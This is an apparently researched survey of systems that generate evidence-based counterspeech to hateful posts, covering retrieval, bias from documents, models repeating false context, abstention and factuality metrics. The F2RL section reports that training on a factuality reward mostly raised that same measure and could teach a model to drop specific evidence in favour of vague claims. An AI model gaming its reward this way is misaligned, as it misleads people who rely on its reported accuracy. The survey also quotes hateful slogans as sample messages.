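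Evidence made GPT-2's replies somewhat more suitable and informative. It also helped with groups that were missing from the training data. When a message called Jews "Christ killers", GPT-2 without evidence generated a defence of Muslims. With evidence (a news report on a book by Pope Benedict XVI), it generated a reply stating that the Jewish people were not responsible for the death of Jesus. The scores were still low, and we can learn little about the search from them because an expert had already shown that the evidence was usable. The raters also did not score whether the replies were true.

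XNLG, another language model, did well on several automatic measures by copying from the evidence. More than 80% of the words in its replies also appeared in the evidence, compared with 26% to 36% for GPT-2, and its replies were three to four times as long as GPT-2's. XNLG scored highest for novelty because copied news sentences look unlike the replies in the training data. The experts rated it the most informative because those sentences are full of facts, but they also found its replies to anti-Muslim messages the least suitable of any model's.

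Copying is also dangerous when the search finds hostile text. For a message calling Islam a cult, the query with the expert's keyphrases returned the sentence "we can never defeat Islam but we can make war against terrorists". XNLG copied it into a reply meant to defend Muslims.

A similar gap between copying and arguing appeared four years later in a competition where each message came with five background sentences. *NLP@IIMAS-CLTL at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation* (Preciado Márquez, Gómez Adorno and colleagues, 2025) describes one system that mostly strung together pieces of those sentences and another that prompted GPT-4o. The first system's output overlapped more with the expert replies, but an LLM judge preferred GPT-4o's freer text. Copying keeps figures intact, which helps if the background sentences are accurate and relevant.

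### When the message is a good query

Hostile wording is less of a problem when the system searches fact-checking articles, because a fact-check normally repeats the claim it examines. Russo and colleagues tested this with claims on all kinds of topics that Full Fact had checked. Each claim came in a neutral version, a version in the style of a social media post, and versions that added an emotion such as anger.

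BM25, a keyword search method, ranked the right article first for 90.3% of the neutral claims but only 77.0% of the social media versions. An embedding search based on a large language model did so for 96.0% and 93.7%. The extra words in a post ("Unbelievable!", "I am absolutely furious") evidently reduce the accuracy of keyword search much more than that of embedding search.

Russo and colleagues also used Llama 2 to reduce each post to its factual claim before searching. For the emotional posts, this raised BM25's success rate from 77.8% to 83.5%. The language-model search's success rate, already 93.8%, fell slightly to 93.2%, perhaps because the shortened claims sometimes lost useful detail.

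Results were much worse when the researchers removed the fact-checking articles and kept only the reliable sources that the fact-checkers had cited. The language-model search had always found part of the right fact-check in its top ten results, but without the fact-checks, its top ten included a relevant passage for only 68.3% of the neutral claims and 65.2% of the social media versions. New rumours about a group are probably closer to this test, since nobody has had time to check them.

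Reducing a message to its factual claim also requires that the message contain one. "53 people died after a vaccine" can be checked with a search, but "Islam is a disease" is an insult, and removing the emotion leaves almost nothing to search for.

### Starting from a counter-claim

Wang and colleagues avoid searching with the hateful message at all. Their system, F2RL, first decides what to argue and then looks for support:

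1. A language model writes five possible counter-claims.
2. The same model compares them in several rounds of voting, and the claim with the most votes wins.
3. The model writes five search queries based on the winning claim.
4. An embedding search uses the queries to fetch passages from Wikipedia.
5. A reranker scores the passages against the claim, and the system keeps the top five.

Wang and colleagues also train the reranker after each search. For a claim c and a relevant passage e, the training tries to reduce this quantity:

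loss = −ln( exp(s(c, e)/τ) / Σ exp(s(c, e′)/τ) )

Here s is the reranker's score for a claim and a passage, the sum covers the relevant and irrelevant passages in the sample, and τ controls how strongly differences in score affect the loss. If one relevant passage scores 0.8, one irrelevant passage scores 0.6, and τ is 0.1, the loss is 0.13. If training lowers the irrelevant passage's score to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.02.

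However, the system chooses its training examples from the reranker's own scores, without human judgements of relevance. Passages that score above one threshold serve as good examples, and those below another serve as bad ones. Training can therefore reinforce the reranker's existing scoring, including its errors. Because the score measures relevance, and a passage that contradicts a claim is usually highly relevant to it, F2RL may sometimes retrieve contrary evidence, though it isn't designed to.

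There is a good case for starting from a counter-claim, because many hateful messages contain no argument to look up, and a clear claim gives the search a target. It also gives the reply a point, where other systems might only list facts. Human experts similarly decide how to answer an insult before they look for a figure. Other systems also select material by stance. *RAUCG* (2023) considers stance when it retrieves material for counterspeech, and *R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues) retrieves earlier arguments to help a debating model keep to its side.

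A search for support may find some even if the claim is wrong or exaggerated. In Wang and colleagues' own example, the model answers the charge that Jews are greedy by claiming that their donations are "a significant portion of the overall giving in the United States". The search finds a figure of 3 billion dollars for the Jewish Federations of North America but does not show what share of the national total this is. The finished reply still includes the claim.

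F2RL has no step that looks for evidence against its claim. The vote does not replace one, because the model votes for the claim that best exposes the error in the hateful message before it has seen any documents. A propagandist could use the same five steps to collect true reports of crimes by migrants.

Fact-checks aren't written to support the reply, and sometimes they confirm part of the hateful message. One message that Martone and colleagues wrote objects to letting people "pour into the country without any checks" and adds that even Obama said it was unfair. The fact-check confirms that the quotation is real. Obama said it in 2005, when he was a senator, and in a longer version of the clip he also says that securing the borders is not enough. In the reply, the expert acknowledges that Obama expressed concern and adds the missing context. A system that started from "Obama never said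 that" would have searched for evidence to support a false claim.

Developers could keep the advantages of a counter-claim by searching twice, once for the claim and once for its opposite. If the second search found stronger evidence, the system could weaken the claim or choose another. This would take more searching, and somebody would still have to decide what counts as stronger evidence.

Retrieving more passages from the same one-sided search is not a substitute. Wang and colleagues found that their factuality score tended to fall as the number of passages rose from one to ten, and they concluded that too much evidence causes hallucination. A simpler explanation is that the score averages over every combination of a passage and a statement in the reply. If a single passage is retrieved and fully supports the reply, the score is 1, but adding four passages on other points lowers it to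 about 0.2, even if the reply stays the same.

### Bias that documents bring in

A model trained to avoid stereotypes may still pick them up from the documents it receives. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, using 16 models and a collection of 64,142 sentences. Each stereotype in the collection, such as "women don't know how to drive", had a counterpart about the opposite group ("men don't know how to drive").

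The models answered multiple-choice questions that gave too little information to answer. In one, a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the question is who the secretary was. The right answer is "unknown". The bias score is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of answers that go against the stereotype, per 100 questions, so an unbiased model scores zero. Each model answered the questions about gender without documents and then with ten retrieved sentences.

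| Model | No documents | Stereotypes only | Mixed collection | Reversed stereotypes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | −0.45 | 12.21 | 5.80 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | 2.12 | 9.67 | 7.24 | 4.81 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.16 | 14.53 | 11.31 | 4.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10.02 | 24.01 | 15.43 | 10.17 |

All 16 models became more biased when the collection contained only stereotypes, although for some the change was small enough to be due to chance. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had almost no bias of its own, but its score still rose to 12.21, so choosing a model with little bias is not enough protection. In a Chinese version of the test, the average score of five models on religious questions also rose, from 1.08 to 9.85.

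The documents mattered much less when the question itself contained the answer, which is somewhat reassuring about systems that retrieve a clear, relevant fact. But a model that responds to "Islam is a disease" using five loosely related sentences is more like the models given unanswerable questions.

BM25 retrieved a smaller share of stereotypes from the mixed collection (46%) than two embedding searches did (49% and 59%), yet several models were most biased with BM25. Counting the stereotypes among the retrieved passages would therefore be a poor way to choose a search method.

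Instructions did little to counter biased documents. A two-step prompt to ignore stereotypes cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 10.02 to 0.69 without documents, but only from 24.01 to 23.00 with stereotyped documents. First summarising the documents in neutral language worked better, lowering Qwen's score to 18.30 and GPT-3.5's from 14.53 to 6.38. The UN and EU system also summarises its paragraphs before writing, mainly to keep the text short, and may benefit in the same way.

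Zhang and colleagues deliberately filled their collection with stereotypes and did not test persuasive writing, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in practice. Official documents probably contain few stereotypes. For GPT-4o mini, the UN and EU system's best search method lowered an automatic safety score only from 0.993 to 0.982. A news archive is riskier, as the "defeat Islam" sentence shows.

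The experiment also did not cover false figures. *Beating Hateful Narratives* warns that web sources may introduce misinformation but does not measure how often that happens. A neutral summary would not correct a false figure, because it removes loaded language but keeps the numbers. If a web page puts the UK's Muslim population at 17 million, the summary will probably repeat that figure.

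## Making the text follow the evidence

After the search, the system adds the retrieved passages to the prompt, usually with an instruction to write from them. The model still generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. The passages change these probabilities because the model learned in pretraining that documents tend to repeat their own figures. If a passage gives the Muslim share of the population of England and Wales as 6.5%, "6.5" becomes much more likely after "Muslims make up". Other figures become less likely but remain possible.

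Suppose the passage raises the probability of "6.5" from 0.1 to 0.9. If the program picks words at random according to their probabilities, about one reply in ten will still contain a different figure. Always picking the most likely word would produce "6.5" every time. But if the model had learned an older figure, "5", so strongly that "5" kept a probability of 0.5 and "6.5" only reached 0.4, that method would put the outdated figure in every reply.

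### When the model remembers something else

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models with prompts that contradicted what the models had learned. In one prompt, they stated that the capital of Poland was London, then asked for Poland's capital. On average, the models gave the memorised answer 30% of the time for capitals and 58% for official languages. Larger models did so more often, partly because smaller models have memorised fewer facts.

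Replacing the question with an opening such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points (80 in the abstract). Every model was more likely to give the answer in the prompt when a fluent passage elaborated on the false claim. Supplying a whole paragraph therefore probably works better than supplying a bare figure.

These models have at most 32 billion parameters, and some date from 2019. More capable models follow documents more consistently. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five of them on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with a sentence that stated a wrong answer as fact. The table shows how often the models repeated that answer.

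| Model | False sentence alone | After the model had given its own answer | With an instruction to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

The last column comes from a smaller test with 100 questions. On the same questions, all five models repeated the false sentence almost every time when they were told to use only the document. Developers can therefore largely stop a model from overriding its documents by telling it to use nothing else, but it will then probably repeat any false figures in them too.

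The opposite instruction protects readers only to the extent that the model knows the facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still repeated 12% of the false statements about obscure subjects, but none about the best-known ones. Many statistics about social groups are also obscure.

The middle column is relevant to systems such as F2RL, in which the model chooses its counter-claim before it sees any documents. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the document's answer for 95% of obscure subjects but only 72% of well-known ones. A model that has already chosen a counter-claim may also sometimes keep it when the evidence disagrees, although this experiment used short factual answers, not arguments.

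A model may also repeat an old census figure even when the prompt contains the new one. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments in which documents had the least influence on answers about changing or disputed facts. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but used questions about stable facts, such as who directed a film, whereas census figures change.

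Strict instructions can also make a model less useful. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, told a small Llama model to answer only from three retrieved passages or reply "Not enough information". It got 77.6% of answers right, compared with 83.7% when it answered from memory without documents. When the passages were off-topic, it abstained in all 147 runs, including on questions it could answer from memory. For a reply to a hateful post, losing some correct facts is probably better than adding false ones. But *Task Matters* (2025) warns against always forcing a model to follow its documents, since the model's own knowledge is sometimes better.

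### When the passages leave a gap

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if some answer is plausible given the information in it, whether or not that answer is true. The passage about the Jewish Federations of North America is sufficient for the question of how much the federations raise, but not for F2RL's claim about the Jewish share of all American giving.

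The models that Joren and colleagues tested abstained less often when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of the questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is expected, since the documents answered many of the questions. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents didn't contain enough information.

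Retrieved passages often cover only part of what a reply needs. A hateful post may accuse migrants of crime, of living on benefits and of taking over the country, and the search may find something useful about only one of these accusations. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested a similar situation with three-part questions on subjects such as visas and university admissions. Without an instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. The rates fell to 0% and 6% when one added sentence told the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover part of the question.

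This pilot had 30 cases, none involving persuasion. A request for a persuasive reply pushes a model to fill gaps in the material in a way that a question about visas does not. Still, the fall is so large that it would be hard to justify leaving such a sentence out of a prompt. The sentence also had little downside, since Llama withheld 7% of the answers that the material contained and Claude withheld none.

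### Claims that go further than the source

Even with the added sentence, Mohammadi's models sometimes overstated the material. "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5", and "many job sites prohibit bots" became an unqualified "no". With that sentence, one LLM judge found unsupported additions in 2% of Claude's answers to the covered parts and 8% of Llama's. A more capable judge found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers.

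Summarizing the evidence can cause the same problem before the model starts to write. A summary might turn the ONS estimate for Great Britain into "3.4 million Muslims live in the UK". The model can then copy the summary exactly and still write something that the original source does not support. A final check will miss the error if it compares the reply with the summary, so the system needs to keep the original paragraph and check the reply against that.

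Persuasive writing encourages this kind of exaggeration. Wang and colleagues list typical sentence patterns in evidence-based counterspeech. In one, the writer says that "studies have shown" something good about the group, then adds a single piece of evidence. A model that follows this pattern will cite studies even if its only evidence is the annual income of one charity, and there may be no such studies.

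### Training a model to use evidence

F2RL was an early attempt, in 2024, to train a model to avoid these errors instead of relying on instructions. The system chooses a counter-claim and retrieves five passages to support it, then a model writes the reply and learns from a score.

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on replies that GPT-4o had written and five volunteers had corrected. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote replies, a program gave each one a two-part score, and training made high-scoring replies more likely.

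For the factuality part, a program splits the reply into triplets, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Jewish Federations of North America – raise annually – more than 3 billion dollars". An entailment model then estimates the probability that each passage supports each triplet. With E passages and T triplets, the reward is the average over all pairs:

factuality = (1/(E × T)) × Σ support(e, t)

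The faithfulness part adds up three numbers:

faithfulness = opposition to the hateful message + similarity to the counter-claim + average similarity to the passages

The total reward is γ × factuality + (1 − γ) × faithfulness, where γ is between 0 and 1. Each of the three faithfulness terms can be about as large as the factuality term, so if γ were 0.5, only about a quarter of the highest possible reward would come from factuality. Training also subtracts a penalty if the model drifts too far from its fine-tuned starting point.

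Because of this averaging, extra passages can lower the score of a fully supported reply. If exactly one of the five passages supports each triplet, the reply scores 0.2. Scoring each triplet by its best passage, instead of the average, would give the reply a score of 1 however many passages there were.

The formula also gives higher scores to vague statements. "Jewish organisations give to charity" might follow from all five passages and score 1, while the 3 billion figure appears in only one and scores 0.2. Training on this reward could therefore teach a model to leave out the specific evidence that the system searched for.

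Wang and colleagues used the same formula to report their results, so they evaluated F2RL's models on the measure they had trained them on. On the CONAN dataset, Llama 3 scored 0.32 when it wrote its own "evidence", 0.37 with retrieved passages and 0.40 after F2RL training. When the researchers removed the factuality reward from the training, the score fell to 0.37, so nearly all of the gain from training came from rewarding the measure itself. Removing the reward for opposing the hateful message likewise lowered the opposition score from 0.83 to 0.75, the untrained model's score with retrieved passages.

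The human ratings are better evidence because the five raters could search the web to check whether the replies were true. They scored a sample of 100 replies from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "OK".

| Model and evidence | Factually correct | Refutes the message | Makes good use of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, evidence from memory | 2.97 | 3.71 | 2.78 |
| GPT-3.5, retrieved evidence | 3.56 | 3.69 | 2.67 |
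| Llama 3, evidence from memory | 2.67 | 3.68 | 2.56 |
| Llama 3, retrieved evidence | 3.34 | 3.54 | 2.76 |
| Llama 3, F2RL | 3.61 | 3.74 | 2.89 |

Retrieval raised the factuality rating by about 0.6 points for both models, and F2RL's training added less than half as much. The sample was so small that the gain from training could be partly due to chance. Even F2RL's replies were rated below "OK" for their use of the evidence.

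One published reply to the claim that "all terrorists are Muslims" has a problem that the rewards do not capture. It mentions Timothy McVeigh and Anders Breivik, who are good counterexamples, but its first piece of evidence is Jamaat ul-Fuqra, which it describes as an Islamic terrorist organisation made up mostly of African Americans. That example supports the accusation and implicates a second group. The factuality reward would still count the statement in the reply's favour because a passage backs it.

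### Searching only when there is a fact to find

F2RL looks for evidence for every message. *Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, August 2026) presents FIRE, a system that first sorts the message into one of five types and looks for evidence for only three of them.

| Type | Example | Web search | Intended reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | "Immigrants increase crime rates" | Yes | Data from authoritative sources |
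| Conspiracy theory | "Jews control the world's banks" | Yes | Explain how the story misleads |
| Stereotype | "Women can't handle leadership" | Yes | Corrections and counterexamples |
| Dehumanising language | "Refugees are parasites" | No | Appeal to moral and legal norms |
| Non-factual hatred | "Muslims are disgusting" | No | Empathy and social norms |

"Islam is a disease" would count as dehumanising, so FIRE would not search for it and would avoid the passages about disease that the 2021 system retrieved for this message. The system works in four steps:

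1. A small program finds similar messages among 3,912 annotated examples.
2. Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, uses these examples to name the target group and the type of hate, explain its choice and write a search query.
3. For the three factual types, the system runs the query on the web.
4. The same model writes the reply from the analysis, the examples and any search results.

Nath and colleagues did not fine-tune the language model. They measured factuality with an entailment model, which checked whether reference evidence supported the claims in each reply. Category accuracy is the share of messages for which the system identified the right type and replied in the intended way.

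| System | Factuality | Category accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 0.969 | 0.702 |
| FIRE without web search | 0.832 | 0.664 |
| FIRE without the annotated examples | 0.795 | 0.599 |
| FIRE without the analysis step | 0.620 | 0.507 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned (the best baseline for factuality) | 0.810 | 0.632 |

Removing the analysis step hurt performance much more than removing the search. Nath and colleagues conclude that a small model does better when it plans the reply separately from writing it. A poor analysis probably also leads to a poor search, or none. The analysis step identified the right type for only 70.3% of test messages, and when it mistakes misinformation for an insult, the model writes without evidence but can still include a statistic.

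The lead over the baselines is harder to interpret. The baselines without retrieval did not have the evidence that the entailment model used to grade them, so a reply with a different but true fact could score badly. Their prompts also told them to "generate concise and factual search queries and evidence", although they had no search tool, so the researchers in effect asked for invented evidence and then marked the models down for it. One example reply in the few-shot prompt says that Jews make up about 0.2% of the world's population. The figure is correct but does not appear in the accompanying evidence, so the example teaches the model to add facts that its evidence does not contain.

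The results table also appears to contain errors. For four fine-tuned baselines, including Llama 3.1 8B, the factuality and category accuracy figures are identical to three decimal places (0.623 in both columns for Llama). One column was probably copied into the other. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model, FIRE's closest rival, is not among the four, so its comparison with FIRE may be unaffected.

Comparing FIRE with and without search is more informative because the rest of the system stays the same. Search raised factuality by 0.137. Only 47% of the messages in the dataset involve a search, and the definition of the factuality score doesn't specify how the others are counted. If the score is an average over all messages and search doesn't affect the others, the gain on messages that involve a search would be about 0.29.

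Thirty human evaluators strongly preferred FIRE's replies to those of the fine-tuned Llama model, but they judged relevance, fluency and argument, not truth. The researchers separately checked 100 search results and classed 92% of the sources as institutional, academic or mainstream, though a reply can still use a good source badly.

In reply to "No muslims are compatible with any Western society", FIRE wrote that London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, "has integrated into Western societies". The argument works because one counterexample refutes a claim about all Muslims. But the reply treats Khan as a newcomer who had to fit in, although he was born in London.

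### Restricting what the model can write

Constrained decoding rules out words that instructions and training only make less likely. Before the model chooses each word, a program sets the probability of every option outside a permitted set to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

A system could, for example, permit only figures that appear in the retrieved passages. With the ONS estimate in the prompt, this rule would have blocked GPT-2's 16,938,000. But it could still allow an official figure that measures something else. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.05 to 3,372,966, the number of Muslims in Great Britain, and 0.01 to 65,288,422, the total population. If the program removes all other options, these probabilities scale up to 0.83 and 0.17, and about one reply in six would say that there are 65 million Muslims in the country.

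Constraints are more reliable for controlling the form of an answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) used a constraint to make three small models fill in the same four fields every time: whether to answer or abstain, the answer, a confidence score and the reasoning. The models always produced the right fields, but their answers were often wrong.

A softer method changes word probabilities without setting any to zero. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier counterspeech system, DART, in which two classifiers steer word choice towards the desired type of reply and away from hatred. The classifiers affect the style and aim of a reply but do not check its facts.

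Developers can also require the model to put a passage number after every factual sentence. Constrained decoding can guarantee that the number belongs to a real passage, and the program can add the link, publisher and date from its own records, so the model cannot invent a source. The passage may still fail to support the sentence, but a reviewer who opens the source for "a significant portion of the overall giving" will quickly see that it contains no overall total.

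FIRE's dataset would suit this approach because its annotators recorded the address, date and author of each source. However, the published reply about Sadiq Khan does not cite any sources.

### Leaving the claim out

A system that finds no evidence can still reply, because much good counterspeech needs no statistics. Withholding a factual claim is therefore less of a loss in persuasive text than in question answering, where the fact is the whole answer.

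Instructions to abstain work well when the evidence is missing, but much less well when it is false. Setiawan told the models to abstain if the information was insufficient. When the passages did not contain the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When Setiawan replaced the right answer in a relevant passage with a plausible wrong one, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the error. Asking them to reason step by step before answering made little difference.

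The instruction requires only that the passages contain an answer, and a false passage can contain one. A propaganda site that gives precise crime figures for migrants would meet this requirement more easily than an honest report that explains why the figures are uncertain.

Training can make models abstain more reliably when they lack evidence. According to *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026), models keep answering without support because their training examples always contain an answer, so training never penalises them for it. The remedy is to train on each question with supporting evidence, with conflicting evidence and with no evidence. Models trained this way learned to abstain when the search had failed, and were about as accurate as before on questions with good evidence. It remains unclear whether they can recognise evidence that is relevant but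 incomplete, which is the more common problem in counterspeech.

Other systems make the decision whether to answer outside the model that writes. Joren and colleagues combined a model's confidence in its answer with a separate judgement of whether the context was sufficient, and withheld the answer if the combined score was too low. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10%. The system in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) searches again when it finds gaps in the evidence, and abstains if gaps remain after a set number of attempts.

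Models can also abstain too much. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that some models declined to answer even when the documents contained enough information, and that small models were especially prone to this. In counterspeech, such a model would write a generic reply about the importance of an inclusive society even if the prompt contained a relevant census figure.

### Checking and revising the draft

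A final check can catch unsupported claims after the model has written a draft. A program splits the draft into separate claims, looks for evidence on each one, and deletes, weakens or replaces those the evidence doesn't support. The passages retrieved before drafting may not be enough, because the model may have added a claim on a subject that nobody searched for. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a checking system that writes new search queries from the claims in the draft.

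Checking against documents doesn't help if the documents are wrong, so Setiawan also tried using the model's memory as a second source. The model answered each question again without documents, and the system abstained if the two answers differed. The share of misleading questions that the models answered fell from 41.6% to 13.3%, but the system also discarded many correct answers. Another check used an entailment model to compare the passages with the answer given without documents. It kept more of the correct answers, but failed when that answer contained the same falsehood as the passage.

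That combination is quite likely for claims about minorities, since a popular misconception can appear both in the training data and on the web page that the search finds. Obscure statistics are also a problem, because both checks accept the document's answer when the model has no confident memory of the fact.

A model may also check its own draft poorly. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested how models respond to inconclusive evidence. When the conversation already contained a confident answer in the model's own voice, Google's Gemma abstained 31.9 percentage points less often than without it, and OpenAI's gpt-oss 6.7 points less often. When a user insisted on the claim instead, gpt-oss abstained 41.3 points more often, possibly because the user also asked it to confirm the claim. Checking the draft in a new conversation, where the model does not see it as its own earlier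 answer, may therefore help.

A model that rewrites a weak sentence can add another unsupported claim, so the system would have to check the new version as well. Deleting the sentence is safer when the rest of the reply can stand without it. If F2RL deleted its claim about Jewish donations as a share of all American giving, its argument would be weaker, but the reply would still include the claim its source supports, that one Jewish organisation raises 3 billion dollars each year.

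## Measuring whether a claim is supported

Most recent measures of factual accuracy follow the same steps. A program splits a text into individual claims and discards those that no evidence could settle. It then looks for evidence on each remaining claim and labels the claim entailed, contradicted or neutral. The score is the share of claims that the evidence supports. FActScore (2023), designed for biographies, works roughly this way, as do the later SAFE and VeriScore, which cover other subjects.

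Suppose a post claims that migrants have taken over the invented town of Aldmere and live off everyone else. A model replies: "Migrants make up 8% of Aldmere's population. Four in five of the adults have jobs, and migrants run a third of the town's shops. Their number has fallen since 2015. They deserve better than this." The program discards the last sentence because it is a value judgement, which leaves four claims. The search finds one document, a report by the town council.

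| Claim | What the report contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Migrants make up 8% of the population | The same figure | Entailed |
| Four in five adult migrants have jobs | Nothing about jobs | Neutral |
| Migrants run a third of the shops | Nothing about shops | Neutral |
| Their number has fallen since 2015 | A rise since 2015 | Contradicted |

The reply scores 25% (1 out of 4) if neutral claims count as errors, 50% (1 out of 2) if the program ignores them, and 75% (3 out of 4) if they count as acceptable.

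Researchers use different rules to decide whether a claim is supported. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses four labels (supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual), and only the first counts as support. In *NewsBench*, a test of AI answers about political news, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) told raters to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and to mark ambiguous claims true.

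The lenient rules work poorly for invented statistics. Documents rarely exist to contradict a claim such as "migrants run a third of the shops in this town", so a made-up figure is usually labelled neutral. The strict rule penalises such figures, but it also penalises true claims when the search misses the right document. The strict rule still seems better for replies to hateful posts, because the writer can leave the claim out.

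The percentage of claims that are supported also doesn't show how many claims a text makes. A reply whose only claim is supported scores 100%. Some tests therefore combine precision, P = S/T, with a form of recall, R = min(1, S/K), where S is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims and K is the number a good answer should contain. The combined score, F1@K, is 2PR/(P + R). If K is 20, that reply scores about 0.10, while a text with 20 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones scores 0.80. Favouring the longer text may be reasonable for biographies, but it would be a bad way to choose between replies on social media.

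*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reply can also score well by including supported claims that are irrelevant to the question, because FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all give credit for them. When the researchers removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every training method that produced long answers. A reply about Aldmere, for example, could raise its score by adding the town's altitude.

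They also found that the evidence source, the value of K and the choice of judge each affected the results more than any of the five training methods they compared. Small differences between scores from different papers therefore mean very little.

### Splitting the text

Two methods can divide the same text into very different numbers of claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, ran four methods on answers by Microsoft's Copilot. The VeriScore method extracted 7,420 claims, and the DnD method extracted 27,717.

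Extracting more claims from a text is not necessarily better. About 11% of the claims DnD extracted did not follow from the source text, compared with about 1% of VeriScore's. But VeriScore's claims covered only 56% of the checkable information, so a check based on them could miss many errors. Claimify, developed by the researchers who ran this comparison, covered 88%, and 99% of its claims followed from the text. It first removes uncheckable material from each sentence, then resolves ambiguous wording, and then splits the sentence into claims. If the context doesn't settle what a sentence means, Claimify drops the sentence.

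Splitting a reply into claims also has no natural stopping point. "Migrants make up 8% of Aldmere's population" implies that Aldmere has a population and that migrants live there. If a program listed those as separate claims, the strict score would rise from 1 out of 4 to 3 out of 6, even though the reply was the same.

A claim can also lose necessary context when it is extracted. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a man who supported government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker that finds him opposing regulation of healthcare may mark it false. A checker can misjudge a statistic about a group in the same way if the extracted claim leaves out the year or the territory.

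Careful prompting seems to prevent most outright distortions when a model extracts claims from a text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found one that misstated the original and 13 that made no sense without their context. Those texts were about people, science and geography. Persuasive text is probably harder to split into claims, since it mixes facts with judgements and hints.

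### Entailment classifiers and claim checkers

An entailment classifier is a fairly small model that takes a passage and a statement and returns three probabilities, such as 0.2 for entailment, 0.1 for contradiction and 0.7 for neutral. It needs so little compute that researchers can run it on thousands of replies.

A standard classifier also makes many mistakes. Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 extracted claims themselves, according to whether each followed from its source text. The classifier disagreed with their labels on 32 claims in one configuration and 12 in another, while a language model with a suitable prompt disagreed on five. The sample is small, but a classifier that gets 15% to 40% of labels wrong could easily hide the difference between two systems.

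The result also depends on whether the classifier scores a whole reply or a single claim. A whole reply is entailed only if every part of it follows from the passage, including sentences such as "They deserve better than this", so good counterspeech is often labelled neutral. *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*, which scores whole replies, therefore warns that a neutral label does not show that a reply is free of unsupported claims. Scoring single claims avoids part of this problem, as long as each claim takes its label from the most relevant passage rather than from an average over all passages, as in F2RL.

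Specialised claim checkers are models trained to judge whether a document supports a statement. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, compared one of the best, MiniCheck, with 12 general language models on 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. They first had to repair the benchmarks, because about 7% of the examples had the wrong label and another 9% were ambiguous, for instance because the document gave 1000.3 and the statement gave 1000.

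The repairs moved MiniCheck from second to fifth place among nine models, with a macro F1 of 0.81, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first with 0.86. (Macro F1 is the average over the labels of a score that falls both when a checker uses a label wrongly and when it misses cases that deserve the label. A perfect score is 1.) MiniCheck did worst on claims that required several steps of reasoning. "Migrants are less likely to commit theft than other residents" is such a claim if the source gives only separate counts of people and convictions.

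The new ranking may slightly disadvantage MiniCheck. The researchers reviewed only examples where a language model had disagreed with the original label, so every correction moved a label towards a language model's answer. The ranking excludes the four models that flagged these examples, but the remaining language models may give similar answers.

Arithmetic claims can be checked more dependably. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, describes VeriFin, a system that translates financial claims into equations and tests them against companies' official filings. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92. A similar program could recalculate percentages from census tables, but someone would still have to choose the right table.

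### Language models as judges

Researchers use LLM judges both to check single claims and to compare whole replies. Checking can work well, as in the UK persuasion experiments, where the GPT-4o checker's scores correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But Hackenburg and colleagues chose messages whose accuracy ranged evenly from 0 to 100, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Most real messages in the experiments were fairly accurate, so the checker had to make finer distinctions among them. A checker can also be consistently too harsh or too lenient and still correlate closely with human fact-checkers.

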